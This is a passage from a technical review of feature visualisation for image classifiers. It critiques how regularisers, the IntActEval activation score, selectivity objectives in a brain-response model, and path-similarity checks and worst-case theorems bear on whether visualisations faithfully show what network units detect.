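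The argument describes the limit. In practice, people stretch an image's contrast before looking at it, which restores the linear neuron's image after an L2 penalty has faded it. At ordinary strengths, a penalty hides differences between models because it treats patterns unequally. If fine detail is penalised 100 times as heavily as coarse structure, the best image for the unit with two frequencies lies along (1, 0.03), and the best image for the changed model lies along (1, −0.03), whatever the value of λ. Their similarity is again 0.998, and stretching the contrast does not make them easier to tell apart.

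Mahendran and Vedaldi argue for restricting the search in this way because classifiers are essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images they learned from, and their behaviour there is of little interest. This is a good argument if the network will only process ordinary photographs. But regularisation can also distort comparisons between a network's layers. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed photographs from AlexNet's activations, they gave the match with the activations a weight of 300 relative to the regularisers in the early layers, but only 1 in the deepest. The regularisers therefore counted 300 times as heavily in the deepest layers, which may explain some of the visible difference between early and late layers.

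A starting image can have the same effect as a strong prior. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski generated starting images for Stable Diffusion with only weak amplification of the target channel, one channel's image contained something like a house. They dismissed it because the same shape appeared for unrelated channels whenever they used the same random seed. Researchers can check a regulariser the same way, by synthesising images for several unrelated units from one seed and discounting whatever they all share.

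### What recent work uses

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 describe their regularisers in enough detail to compare.

| Work | Penalties | Random transformations | Fourier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flovik | L2, total variation | Jitter, rotation, resizing | None |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | None | Jitter, rotation, resizing | Fourier parameterisation, printed without scale factors |
| Cowsik and colleagues | Total variation | Jitter, rotation, resizing, colour shifts, added noise | Fourier parameterisation, scaled by 1/frequency |
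| Szokalski and Modrzejewski | Limits on the range of values; total variation for raw channels only | Jitter, rotation, resizing | Gradient scaled by 1/frequency |

All four use random transformations, and three use total variation for at least some units. None of them clips unimportant pixels or blurs the image itself, although Szokalski and Modrzejewski blur the gradient for raw channels. Cowsik and colleagues add noise to every pixel and reduce it to zero by the end of the search. They say this helps large structures form first, because large structures survive noise better than fine ones.

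The number of steps ranges from 100 for Szokalski and Modrzejewski to 1,000 for Zhu and Cangelosi and 2,048 for Cowsik and colleagues. Szokalski and Modrzejewski correctly note that scaling the gradient by frequency does not move the local peaks, but after only 100 steps the scaling may still determine much of how the image looks. They kept the scaling because the images looked better or no worse with it in nearly every comparison.

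They also describe a case in which regularisation changed what an image showed. For one sparse autoencoder feature, mild regularisation gave a muddy texture that resembled a crowd. Stronger random transformations gave something like a cable, and cables also appeared in the dataset images that activated the feature most. They suggest that the regulariser helped the search escape an uninterpretable local peak. The match with the dataset images is better evidence for this than the picture's clarity, because the regulariser had no access to those images. But this is a single feature, and they chose their settings by looking at the results.

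## Does regularisation lower activation, and is that a loss of faithfulness?

Regularisation usually lowers the activation of a feature visualisation. Gathers and colleagues treat this as a loss of faithfulness because they define a faithful visualisation as one that maximises activation. Their experiments support the drop in activation more strongly than the conclusion about faithfulness. An image with lower activation can be a better guide to a unit if the higher activation comes from patterns that activate much of the network or rarely occur in photographs.

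### How IntActEval scores a method

IntActEval compares different ways of running the search on the same network. Each search starts from random noise. Gathers and colleagues save the image after every step, pass it through the network again and record its activation aₜ. The score is the area under the resulting curve over n = 250 steps, by the trapezoidal rule:

score = Σ (aₜ + aₜ₊₁)/2, with t running from 0 to n − 1

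They prefer the area to the final activation because they think a single point can be misleading. But a user normally looks only at the last image, and a method can score higher on area even if its last image is worse by their own standard. For example, a search that jumps to an activation of 10 and stays there scores about 2,500, while one that climbs steadily from 0 to 16 scores 2,000, although its last image activates the network more.

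They tested seven convolutional networks: AlexNet, DenseNet, EfficientNet, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. They took versions pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They made a standard and an adversarially trained version of each network, and ran each of five search methods ten times on every version, for a total of 700 searches.

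| Method | What it adds to plain gradient ascent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Random noise (σ = 0.5) on every pixel value at every step | Best on five networks |
| Plain ascent | Nothing | Best on two networks |
| Frequency penalties | L2 decay of 0.00001 and two kinds of pixel clipping at the 15th percentile, at every step; a bilateral filter at every third step | Third overall |
| Transformations | A shift of up to 4 pixels every 10 steps; a rotation of up to 5 degrees every 20 steps | Fourth overall, nearly level with third |
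| Transformations and frequency penalties | Both of the above | Last |

The differences between methods were statistically significant, but their size is hard to judge because the scores appear only in charts with a logarithmic scale. According to one passage in the paper, the three methods with transformations or frequency penalties give smoother images and also have the higher faithfulness scores. This contradicts the ranking in the table, but it is probably a slip, since the abstract, the charts and the conclusion all match the table.

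Gathers and colleagues attribute the result to these regularisers restricting the gradient, which makes it harder for the search to reach large activations. They argue that an implausible image should not count against the method that produced it, because the network may simply have learned less recognisable features. They recommend plain ascent on an adversarially trained network. The noise method had comparable scores, so they chose between the two by how the images look, and the noise left more visible artefacts.

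### How much of the ranking follows from the definition

Plain ascent tries to maximise activation, and the IntActEval score adds up activation. For a penalty R and a search that always finds the best image, one can prove that regularisation never helps. Let x₁ be the best image when the penalty has weight λ₁, and x₂ the best image for a larger weight λ₂. Each is at least as good as the other on its own objective:

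a(x₁) − λ₁R(x₁) ≥ a(x₂) − λ₁R(x₂)

a(x₂) − λ₂R(x₂) ≥ a(x₁) − λ₂R(x₁)

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(R(x₁) − R(x₂)) ≥ 0, so R(x₁) ≥ R(x₂). The first line then implies that a(x₁) ≥ a(x₂). A stronger penalty therefore never raises the activation.

The proof holds for every network and every penalty, including one that removes only artefacts, so a drop in activation is not evidence that the regulariser has removed something the unit detects in photographs. The low-pass image of the two-frequency unit in the previous section had less than a third of the attainable activation, but it showed what caused 92% of the variation on natural images. *VITAL* (2025), which introduces a method for matching visualisations to the activations that real images cause, treats the same kind of drop as an improvement. The method discourages artificial features that may activate a neuron strongly but lie far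 from real inputs, and the paper attributes the lower faithfulness of existing visualisations to irrelevant features.

Real searches do not always find the best image, so the experiment could have come out differently. A regulariser might help the search leave a poor local peak and end with a higher activation than plain ascent. Gathers and colleagues give this as the reason for adding noise. The noise method's success is therefore the only result in the ranking that the definition doesn't predict.

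The score can also put random transformations at a disadvantage. They are usually meant to produce a high average activation over shifted and rotated copies of the image, but IntActEval measures only the activation of the unaltered image. Suppose one image gives an activation of 10 in its exact position and 0 after a small shift, while another gives 8 in both positions. The first has the higher IntActEval score (10 against 8), but the second has the higher average over both positions (8 against 5). If the unit's response to photographs changes little when they move by a pixel, the average seems more relevant.

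Most recipes also compute the gradient on a newly transformed copy of the image at every step, whereas this experiment applied a new shift in only one step out of ten. The search therefore had time to rebuild patterns that depend on exact position before the next shift disrupted them. The results may not carry over to the stronger transformations that most researchers use.

Transformations scored much higher than frequency penalties on DenseNet, but much lower on SqueezeNet. Gathers and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on different features, and that the score falls most when a regulariser filters out features that a particular network needs. This is plausible, and one could test it by applying the same filters to photographs. If the suggestion is right, the network whose visualisations lost more activation should also lose more accuracy.

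### Whether the images simply grew

A search can also raise the activation by making the pixel values larger, without changing the pattern. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied what happens when one multiplies an image by an ever larger number β. Their networks use ReLU, the usual cut-off at zero, or a variant of it, and such a network is piecewise linear: it divides the space of images into finitely many regions and behaves like a linear function inside each. They proved that, once β is large enough, the image βx stays in a single region. The activation is then

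a(βx) = β(V·x) + c

where V and c are fixed for that region. If V·x is positive, the activation grows without limit as β increases.

This growth matters little when pixels must stay in a fixed range, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to ordinary images for this reason. Fixing the image's norm also prevents the growth, so *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) defines a visualisation as having a norm of one. Without a limit of this kind, many units have no image that maximises their activation, so "the most faithful image" in Gathers and colleagues' sense does not exist for them.

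Neither the equations nor the pseudocode for IntActEval include a limit on pixel values. This could favour the noise method in particular. The starting image has noise with a spread of σ, and each of the 250 steps adds independent noise with the same spread. Variances add up, so without any help from the gradient, the final spread would be

σ√251 ≈ 15.8σ

With σ = 0.5 as the standard deviation, the spread of the noise grows from 0.5 to about 7.9 over the 250 steps, whereas the pixel values of photographs usually run from 0 to 1. Patternless noise can still activate a network. If a neuron's weights have length 1 and it sets negative results to zero, its average output for noise with spread s is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. This average would rise from 0.2 to 3.2 even if the search never used the gradient.

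The bilateral filter, by contrast, averages noise away, so the frequency-penalised images may have scored lower partly because their pixel values stayed smaller. (The L2 decay is too weak to matter here, since it shrinks the image by only about 0.25% over the whole search.)

This may not have happened. Gathers and colleagues write that they normalise the change at each step so that no method gains from making larger changes, but their equations and pseudocode don't include this normalisation. If the program did normalise the steps, or kept the pixels in range, the noise method's success would need another explanation. The paper doesn't report two simple checks that would settle the matter: rescaling all images to the same norm before scoring them, and running a search that adds noise but ignores the gradient.

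The evidence that the searches had converged does not rule out growth either. Gathers and colleagues stopped after 250 steps because the activation was then changing by less than 0.1% per step, but they report this check only for MobileNetV2. That network uses neurons whose output cannot exceed 6, so its activations must eventually level off, however large the pixels become. Ordinary ReLU neurons have no such limit. If their activation kept growing by the same amount at every step, it would still be rising by about 0.4% per step at step 250.

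### A whole layer as the target

Gathers and colleagues visualised the mean of all the activations in the last convolutional layer, a(x), rather than a single neuron, channel or class. This mean can be called a unit, since it is a direction in the layer that weights every neuron equally, but it is an unusual one. Nobody is likely to ask what a network's last layer responds to on average, and there is no particular object that the image ought to show.

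A mean over the whole layer is high for patterns that excite many neurons at once, such as high contrast or strong noise. The same search on a single neuron would have to find something that neuron responds to, and a regulariser might reduce activation by more or less than it did here. The ranking therefore needs to be repeated on single neurons before it can guide the choice of method for them.

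The choice of target also weakens one of the paper's more striking conclusions. Because the noisiest images had the highest scores, Gathers and colleagues argue that these networks use noise as a feature for telling classes apart. But noise can raise the mean activation without affecting the classification. Suppose one neuron's activation is the score for "cat" and another's is the score for "dog". Noise that raises both by 5 raises their mean by 5 but doesn't change which is higher. To show that the networks use noise to classify, one would have to show that it changes which class scores highest.

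### Adversarially trained networks

In adversarial training, researchers alter the training photographs so that the classifier gets them wrong, then train it to classify the altered versions correctly. Gathers and colleagues made the alterations with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the classifier's error while keeping the total change small. A network trained this way has to rely less on faint patterns that an attacker could easily add.

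For each of the five methods, they found no significant difference in score between the standard and the adversarially trained networks. From this and the better-looking images, they conclude that adversarial training makes visualisations more plausible without making them less faithful. The scores cannot support the claim about faithfulness, because the scale of a layer's activations is arbitrary. Multiplying the weights and biases of a ReLU network's last convolutional layer by ten and dividing the weights of the next layer by ten leaves the class scores for every image unchanged, but makes the IntActEval score for a given image ten times as high. This is not a problem when comparing methods on one network, but it means that neither a difference in score between two networks nor the lack of one shows whether their images are equally faithful.

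The evidence on plausibility is also informal. For six of the seven networks, all except ResNet, the paper shows images from the standard version only. It does cite several earlier studies that found more recognisable explanations for adversarially trained networks.

The advice may still be good for a different reason. Adversarial training should reduce the network's response to fine patterns, whereas a regulariser only removes them from the image. In the two-frequency unit, that would mean shrinking the weight of 3 on fine detail, so that the plain search produces a coarser image without a filter. Any recognisable structure in that image must then come from the network.

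The drawback is that the image shows a different network. If a hospital already uses a standard classifier, a clear visualisation of an adversarially trained replacement reveals little about the faults of the one in use. Gathers and colleagues also note that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. The advice therefore suits people who can still choose which network to deploy, rather than those who have to audit an existing one.

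The same group went further in this direction in *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations* (Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues, 2023), removing the backgrounds from training images so that the network would learn more recognisable features of the main object. Nielsen's dissertation, *Unifying Explainability and Machine Learning* (2025), argues that robust and inherently explainable models give more trustworthy explanations than methods applied after training, and that developers should treat explainability as part of building a model.

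### Selectivity in a brain-response model

Bladon and Bent, who synthesised images for regions of the brain-response model TRIBE v2, did not simply maximise the predicted response of the target region. When they tried that, the images tended to drive many regions at once, because the model's predictions for neighbouring regions rise and fall together. They therefore maximised

(mean response of the target region) − (mean response of the rest of the cortex)

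with a mild frequency penalty. This rewards selectivity, which means driving the target more than other regions.

Their results show how easily activation and selectivity can favour different images. The image they made for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, gave V1 a predicted response of 0.155. The image for V2, the next area, gave V1 a slightly higher response, 0.158, so it is the more faithful picture of V1 by the activation test. But the V1 image is more selective. It drove V1 by 0.19 more than the average of the six other regions they studied, compared with 0.15 for the V2 image. The two images look much alike, so the choice between them matters little here.

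Bladon and Bent also tested how restricting the search affects the image for the fusiform face area. In one comparison, they started the search on a 64 × 64 grid and moved to 128 and then 256, instead of using full resolution from the start. This raised selectivity, measured as the face area's response divided by the mean response of the other regions, from 3.59 to 13.33. They attribute the increase to the search settling on an overall structure before it can use fine detail to raise the response in less meaningful ways. The coarse start changes only the path of the search, because the last stage allows full resolution and so excludes no image from the final result.

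This is a large improvement, but the measure is fragile. Predicted responses can be negative, so the responses of the other regions can cancel out and leave a denominator close to zero. In the main experiment, the six other regions had responses between −0.147 and 0.189 to the face-area image, with a mean of only 0.006, which gives a ratio of about 55. If the response of the motion area had been 0.15 instead of 0.189, the mean would have been slightly negative and the ratio meaningless. Bladon and Bent do not report the separate responses behind 3.59 and 13.33, so the coarse start may have raised the response of the face area, lowered the others, or both. It is therefore not known whether this regulariser lowered activation.

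On the same 64 × 64 grid, the colour image reached an activation of 0.343 and the greyscale image 0.339, a difference of about 1%, although the search had three times as many numbers to adjust in colour. The colour image had a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture over the face. Bladon and Bent conclude that part of its activation came from this adversarial texture. They chose greyscale for their main results because they consider its activation "a more faithful measure" of how strongly facial structure drives the region.

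Gathers and colleagues treat higher activation as the sign of faithfulness, while Bladon and Bent accept a slightly lower activation because they trust its source more. Bladon and Bent's reasoning is more convincing in principle, because they consider what produced the activation. But they judged the source by eye, when they could have filtered the texture out of the colour image and measured how much of the 0.343 activation remained. The greyscale image is also still a super-stimulus, so removing colour has hardly made it typical of real faces. A greyscale search also cannot show whether the model's face area responds to skin colour.

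They warn against choosing images by activation alone. Of five runs for the face area, the one with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, so they recommend choosing a representative image by inspection. This gives a better illustration, but it favours plausible images, and someone who expects a face will tend to choose the run that shows one. Publishing all the runs, as they did for every cell but one, is safer.

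### Why activation and selectivity disagree

The two measures disagree whenever units respond to some of the same patterns. For example, two linear units with weights w and v, each of length 1, respond to much the same patterns if w·v = 0.8. The table compares the image that most activates the target unit w with the image that maximises the difference between the two units' activations. Both images have length 1.

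| Image | Target unit | Other unit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation (along w) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Highest difference (along w − v) | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.63 |

The selective image triples the difference but loses two-thirds of the activation, and part of the increase comes from suppressing the other unit. The face-area image likewise lowered the predicted response of the region for places and scenes to −0.147.

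Which image better explains the unit depends on how much the shared patterns vary in the images of interest. If all patterns vary equally, the selective image captures only 10% of the variance in the target's activation, so it is a poor guide to what the unit does. Subtracting similar units risks producing such an image. For example, a selective image for "dog" might leave out fur because the "wolf" unit also responds to it, even though fur is a large part of what excites the "dog" unit.

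The result reverses if the shared part is something like fine texture, which excites both units but is weak in photographs. If the texture varies a tenth as much as the pattern that separates the units, the selective image captures 92% of the variance. The image with the highest activation would consist mostly of the shared texture and would draw a viewer's attention to the wrong thing. Bladon and Bent probably faced a similar situation when they tried plain maximisation, though they didn't measure how much the shared patterns vary in real video.

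Their comparison of two objectives shows the same trade-off in a real model. They subtracted only the responses of V4 and the motion area, with a smaller weight, instead of the mean response of the whole cortex. V4 and the motion area were the two regions that plain maximisation for the face area had excited most.

| Response to the face-area image | Subtracting the rest of the cortex | Subtracting V4 and the motion area |
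|---|---|---|
| Face area | 0.339 | 0.289 |
| V4 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Motion area | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The second image has 15% lower activation than the first, but it drives the face area 3.6 times as much as the average of V4 and the motion area, compared with 2.2 times for the first. Bladon and Bent call the second objective more principled but kept the first, which is simpler and gave better results on their main measures.

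Image classifiers present the same choice, between maximising a class's raw score and maximising its probability. Maximising the probability rewards selectivity, because the search can succeed by making the other classes less likely, as *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) also points out. That may be why Simonyan and colleagues got poor images from probabilities, even though subtracting other regions helped Bladon and Bent. A photograph of a dog usually scores high for "dog" and fairly high for similar animals. An image that raises the probability of "dog" by lowering all the other scores may be highly selective but look nothing like what the unit responds to in practice.

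## Do feature visualisations show how a network processes natural images?

Feature visualisations of Inception-V1's class outputs mostly do not show how the network processes natural images. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations caused by visualisations and photographs. In most layers, the activations for a class's visualisation were no closer to those for photographs of that class than the activations for photographs of other classes were. They also proved that knowing which images produce a unit's highest and lowest activation is not, in general, enough to predict its response to other images. The experiment covers one network and the proofs concern worst cases, so neither rules out that visualisations are often informative.

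### The path-similarity check

The check applies the processing test, which asks whether a visualisation excites the same intermediate units as photographs do, to every layer in turn:

1. Synthesise images for a class output, and collect photographs of the class that the network classifies correctly.
2. Pass them all through the network and record every activation in one layer.
3. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the activations for two photographs of the same class (r_same), for two photographs of different classes (r_diff), and for a visualisation and a photograph of its class (r_vis). Average each over many pairs.
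4. Rescale the result, then repeat for the next layer:

s = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

The score is 1 if the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as photographs of other classes do. For example, if the three correlations are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.32, s is 0.1. A visualisation can score near zero and still correlate somewhat with photographs of its class, because any two photographs have a good deal in common.

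Geirhos and colleagues chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and compared activations in 138 layers and sub-layers. They used a sample of pairs of photographs because they estimated that comparing every pair would take about 1,800 years. They made the visualisations with the standard recipe of Olah and colleagues, which uses Fourier scaling and random transformations, so the check concerns regularised images.

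The score stayed close to zero through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same pattern. Some rise at the end is expected, because the search increases the class score and the last layers feed directly into it. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers can arise in different ways.

The low scores in the middle layers matter most, because Geirhos and colleagues do not expect agreement on low-level features. Exactly where the score starts to rise is uncertain, because they smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers. They also left out a few layers where r_same and r_diff differed by less than 0.01, because dividing by such a small difference would mostly magnify noise.

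### Other reasons for a low score

The correlation depends on both which features appear and where they appear. Inception-V1's largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at each of 112 × 112 positions, and the check compares them position by position. If a channel that responds to paws outputs 5 and 0 at two positions for one photograph, and 0 and 5 for another, the correlation over those positions is −1, even though each photograph contains one paw.

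Photographs of a class often have the object near the middle, while visualisations tend to repeat fragments of it all over the frame. This difference in layout may explain part of the low score. It could also explain part of the late rise, because the grid of positions shrinks towards the end of the network. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would remove the effect.

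A reviewer suggested another reason, that visualisations fail simply because they are unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recomputing the two baselines, r_same and r_diff, with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard classifiers lose roughly 10 to 15 points of accuracy. NINCO has only photographs of things outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still processed much more similarly to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

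This rules out unfamiliarity alone as the explanation. But unfamiliar photographs still have the colours, contrast and fine detail typical of photographs. A more demanding control would use line drawings or paintings of cats that the network classifies correctly. If these also scored near zero, a low score would be weaker evidence against feature visualisations, because the network would have classified the drawings and paintings correctly despite their low scores.

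*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) also reports that visualisations almost always excite units about ten times more strongly than photographs do. Multiplying every activation by ten would not lower a rank correlation, because the order would stay the same, but such strong excitation may also change the pattern of activations. The paper describes stopping the search once the activation matched that of photographs. The resulting images looked no more natural, had much less contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. Running the path check on these images would show whether the excess activation matters.

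Finally, the check counts every activation in a layer, whether or not it contributes to the class score. *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, which makes similar layer-by-layer comparisons for saliency methods, including on ResNet-50, notes that activation measurements alone do not isolate the cause, so it combines them with an intervention on the network. Without an intervention, a visualisation can score lower for leaving out an irrelevant background. A misleading visualisation can also pass. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, all the cows in the training data stand on grass, so a unit may respond only to the grass. A realistic image of cows on grass would then pass the check but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

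Even with these doubts, the result is hard to dismiss. If a visualisation of "cat" shared many features with photographs of cats, it should normally resemble them more than a photograph of a pizza does, even if its odd layout reduces the resemblance somewhat.

### Repetitions and newer networks

*Feature Accentuation* repeated the check on Inception-V1 with 50 random classes and 1,751 photographs, using Pearson correlation. Conventional visualisations again scored well below photographs in most layers. The low score is therefore not limited to the ten classes in the first experiment, but both experiments used the same network.

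Images made with the paper's own method, which starts from a photograph, did as well as photographs or better. A moderate regulariser worked best, because a strong one gave excellent scores in early layers but worse scores in later ones. Starting from a photograph of the right class helps considerably, although the comparison left out each image's own starting photograph.

A synthetic image can resemble photographs of a class more than they resemble each other, although Geirhos and colleagues describe the similarity between photographs as the most one can hope for. Suppose half the variance in each photograph's activations comes from a pattern shared by the class and the rest is specific to that photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, but an image that produced only the shared pattern would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with each of them. A high score therefore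 shows that an image is typical of its class, but not what the class output depends on. *Feature Accentuation* itself warns that realistic images are not automatically good explanations, and that an image may have to depart from the photograph to expose a spurious feature.

For newer networks, *VITAL* provides less direct evidence, because it compares activations only in the second-to-last layer, for five breeds of dog. Visualisations made with a Fourier parameterisation all landed in nearly the same place, far from the photographs of any breed. ResNet-50 assigned such visualisations to the intended class only 21.3% of the time, compared with 60.1% for ConvNeXt and 17.0% for ViT-L-32, a vision transformer. A visualisation can raise the intended class's score and still be misclassified if it raises another class's score more. These results come from a paper promoting a rival method, but they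 suggest that the late recovery in Inception-V1 may not occur in every network.

All these checks were run only on images made for class outputs. Geirhos and colleagues chose class outputs because their meaning is known in advance. Most users of feature visualisation want to understand units in the middle of a network, and the checks don't show whether images made for those units would pass. An image made for a unit in an early layer has fewer layers in which its processing could differ from that of natural images.

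### Predicting a unit from its extremes

The theoretical argument of Geirhos and colleagues starts from the prediction test. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the search works perfectly, and they give the user more than a single visualisation normally provides:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

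The feature visualisation Φ(f) consists of the images with the lowest and highest activation, together with those two activation values. A decoder D is any rule that a person or computer can follow to predict the activation for every possible image from Φ(f). The error ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ is the largest gap between the predicted and actual activation on any image.

Proposition 1 states that some decoder D satisfies, for every function f,

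‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The decoder always guesses the midpoint of the activation range. If activations range from 0.2 to 0.8, it guesses 0.5, which is wrong by at most 0.3. It calculates this guess from the range's two endpoints, without using the images.

Theorem 1 shows that no decoder can promise anything better. It applies to several classes of functions, including neural networks. For every decoder D and every f in the class, there is another function f′ in the same class with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

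‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

The proof works by finding two functions with the same extremes that differ as much as possible in between. With an image of one pixel, whose brightness is x, a simple pair is:

- p(x) = 0 up to x = 0.5, and 2x − 1 above it
- q(x) = 2x up to x = 0.5, and 1 above it

Units p and q both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. A user who sees only the black pixel, the white pixel and the two activations can't tell the units apart, so they must make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5, p is 0 and q is 1. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 either way, and any other guess is worse for one of them. Unit p responds only to bright pixels, while q responds to almost anything that isn't black.

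(One might object that p is at its minimum for every x up to 0.5, so the black pixel is only one of many lowest points. Tilting the flat parts slightly removes this objection. If p passes through 0.01 at the halfway point and q through 0.99, each has a single minimum and a single maximum, and any guess is still wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.)

The same pair illustrates Theorem 2, which concerns the easier task of predicting whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. At x = 0.5 the right answer is "minimum" for p and "maximum" for q, so giving the same answer for both is wrong for one of them.

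Both theorems measure error only on the worst image, which is a harsher test than it may sound. Drawing a straight line between the two extremes, and so predicting x, gives an average error of 0.25 on either p or q, while guessing the midpoint gives 0.375. The straight line is no improvement under the theorems' measure, because both guesses are wrong by 0.5 at the worst point. Geirhos and colleagues say they could prove the same results for average errors, with constants that depend on the number of dimensions. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so such a constant might make the result very weak.

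But the straight line helps only if the unit changes gradually. If p stays near 0 until x = 0.99 and q is already near 1 at x = 0.01, the line has an average error of about 0.5 for each function, which is no better than guessing the midpoint. The extremes help predict the values in between only if we know something else about the function.

### Which assumptions help

Geirhos and colleagues considered a series of such assumptions. "No" in the table means that for every function in the class, apart from special cases such as constant functions, another function in the class has the same extremes and makes the decoder fail.

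| What the user knows about the unit | Can one predict its activation, exactly or within a small error? | Can one predict whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| Its activation changes by at most L times the largest change in any pixel value (Lipschitz, with L known) | No | Only for small L |
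| It is linear, plus a constant, within each of several regions (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| Raising pixel values never lowers the activation, or never raises it (monotonic) | No | No |
| Its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points (convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixel values, plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
| It is affine with a single input | Yes | Yes |
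| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers need qualifying. For example, a convex function cannot rise above the line between its extremes, so the best guess at its value lies below that line, and the guaranteed minimum error falls from half the function's range to a quarter of it.

A small L helps because it forces the activation to change gradually. Since pixel values differ by at most 1, the general result stops applying only if L is less than twice the unit's range. Changing every pixel by 4/255, which is hardly visible, could then move the activation by at most about 3% of its range. Adversarial examples show that ordinary classifiers are much less smooth than this. Adversarial training should reduce L. Geirhos and colleagues expect visualisations to become more reliable when L is small enough, but they don't show that it is small enough in existing robust networks.

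The row for affine functions seems to contradict the earlier example of the linear neuron, whose visualisation was a scaled copy of its weights. The difference is in the limits on pixel values. When each pixel must lie between 0 and 1 and nothing else restricts the image, the search sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0. The image then shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. For example, these two units both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0):

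f₁ = 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01

f₂ = 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99

The first depends almost entirely on the first pixel and the second on the second pixel. For the image (1, 1), their activations are 0.99 and 0.01.

Geirhos and colleagues remark that regularisation could make affine functions predictable even with bounded pixels. If zero stands for mid-grey and the L2 penalty is strong enough to keep all pixels within their limits, the best image is again proportional to the weights. It would show f₁ as a bright pixel next to an almost grey one, and f₂ as an almost grey pixel next to a dark one. Here the regulariser lowers the activation but makes the image a better guide to the unit, so it increases faithfulness as measured by the prediction test.

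### Are trained networks more regular?

These theorems describe worst cases, and networks trained on photographs may behave far better. The row for trained networks does little to rule this out, because a network belongs to that class if it minimises the average error on some dataset. The proof uses a dataset of images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel grids, with labels chosen to produce the required function. This leaves open whether training on ImageNet would ever produce such a pair.

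Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are too simple to be dismissed as functions that training would never find. This is partly fair, since a single ReLU neuron can compute the function p, which is 2·max(0, x − 0.5). They concede that they can't say how often such cases arise in practice, and they leave this as an open problem because solving it would require a much better theory of what networks learn from real data.

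In a sense, the theorems also prove too much. Without assumptions about a function, its values at any finite number of points don't guarantee its value at the next one, so testing a classifier on 50,000 photographs would fail by the same standard. Geirhos and colleagues extend their result from synthetic images to dataset images, noting that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and behave very differently close by.

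Unlike a visualisation, a random sample of photographs supports statistical conclusions about a unit's average response to similar photographs, though not about the worst case. A visualisation is deliberately unrepresentative, because it is the most extreme image the search could find. Its value as a guide depends on whether units in real networks tend to respond to images that resemble the ones that activate them most.

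Whether feature visualisations show how a network processes natural images has to be tested by experiment. People do predict some units from visualisations better than chance. This is consistent with the theorems, because viewers' guesses can happen to suit the units that occur in practice. Geirhos and colleagues also looked at whether simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they measured how sharply the gradient turned during the search for a visualisation and compared this with existing scores of how well people understood each unit. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps were somewhat easier to understand, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A second measure, the distance of the whole search from a straight line, showed no relation (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary, and the correlation weakened when they included later steps, so the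 result at most justifies further study.

The theorems thus rule out a guarantee based on the visualisation alone. They don't show that visualisations of actual networks are uninformative.

### Visualisations in an outside audit

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a model's owner can alter its feature visualisations while leaving its accuracy nearly unchanged. They concluded that the visualisations are not a reliable tool for a third party, such as a regulator, that did not train the model, although others had proposed using them for such audits.

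This limit applies only if the owner is trying to deceive, whereas the path check and the theorems also apply to models that have not been manipulated. An auditor usually cannot tell in advance whether an owner is honest. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining visualisations with other methods, such as dataset images, but point out that an owner can manipulate the choice of dataset images too. They expect any particular manipulation to be easy to detect once known, and new ones to then replace it, as happens with adversarial attacks and defences.

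On a poster about the work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues advise using feature visualisation to explore a network and generate hypotheses, rather than to confirm them. An auditor who sees a visualisation full of fur would then have a reason to test the unit on photographs with and without fur. The auditor should choose those photographs independently and run the submitted model on them, since any conclusion should rest on the unit's response to them.

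## Can priors taken from natural images make visualisations more faithful?

Priors taken from natural images (built-in assumptions about what an image should look like) make feature visualisations look more like photographs, but researchers have much less evidence that they make them more faithful. The main sources are the average frequencies of photographs, the activations that photographs cause inside the network, and image generators trained on photographs. Images made with these priors tend to score well on similarity to photographs, but the priors largely guarantee this. The most convincing test on networks with known differences used a generator and had encouraging results, but the researchers judged them by eye.

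### Fixing the frequencies

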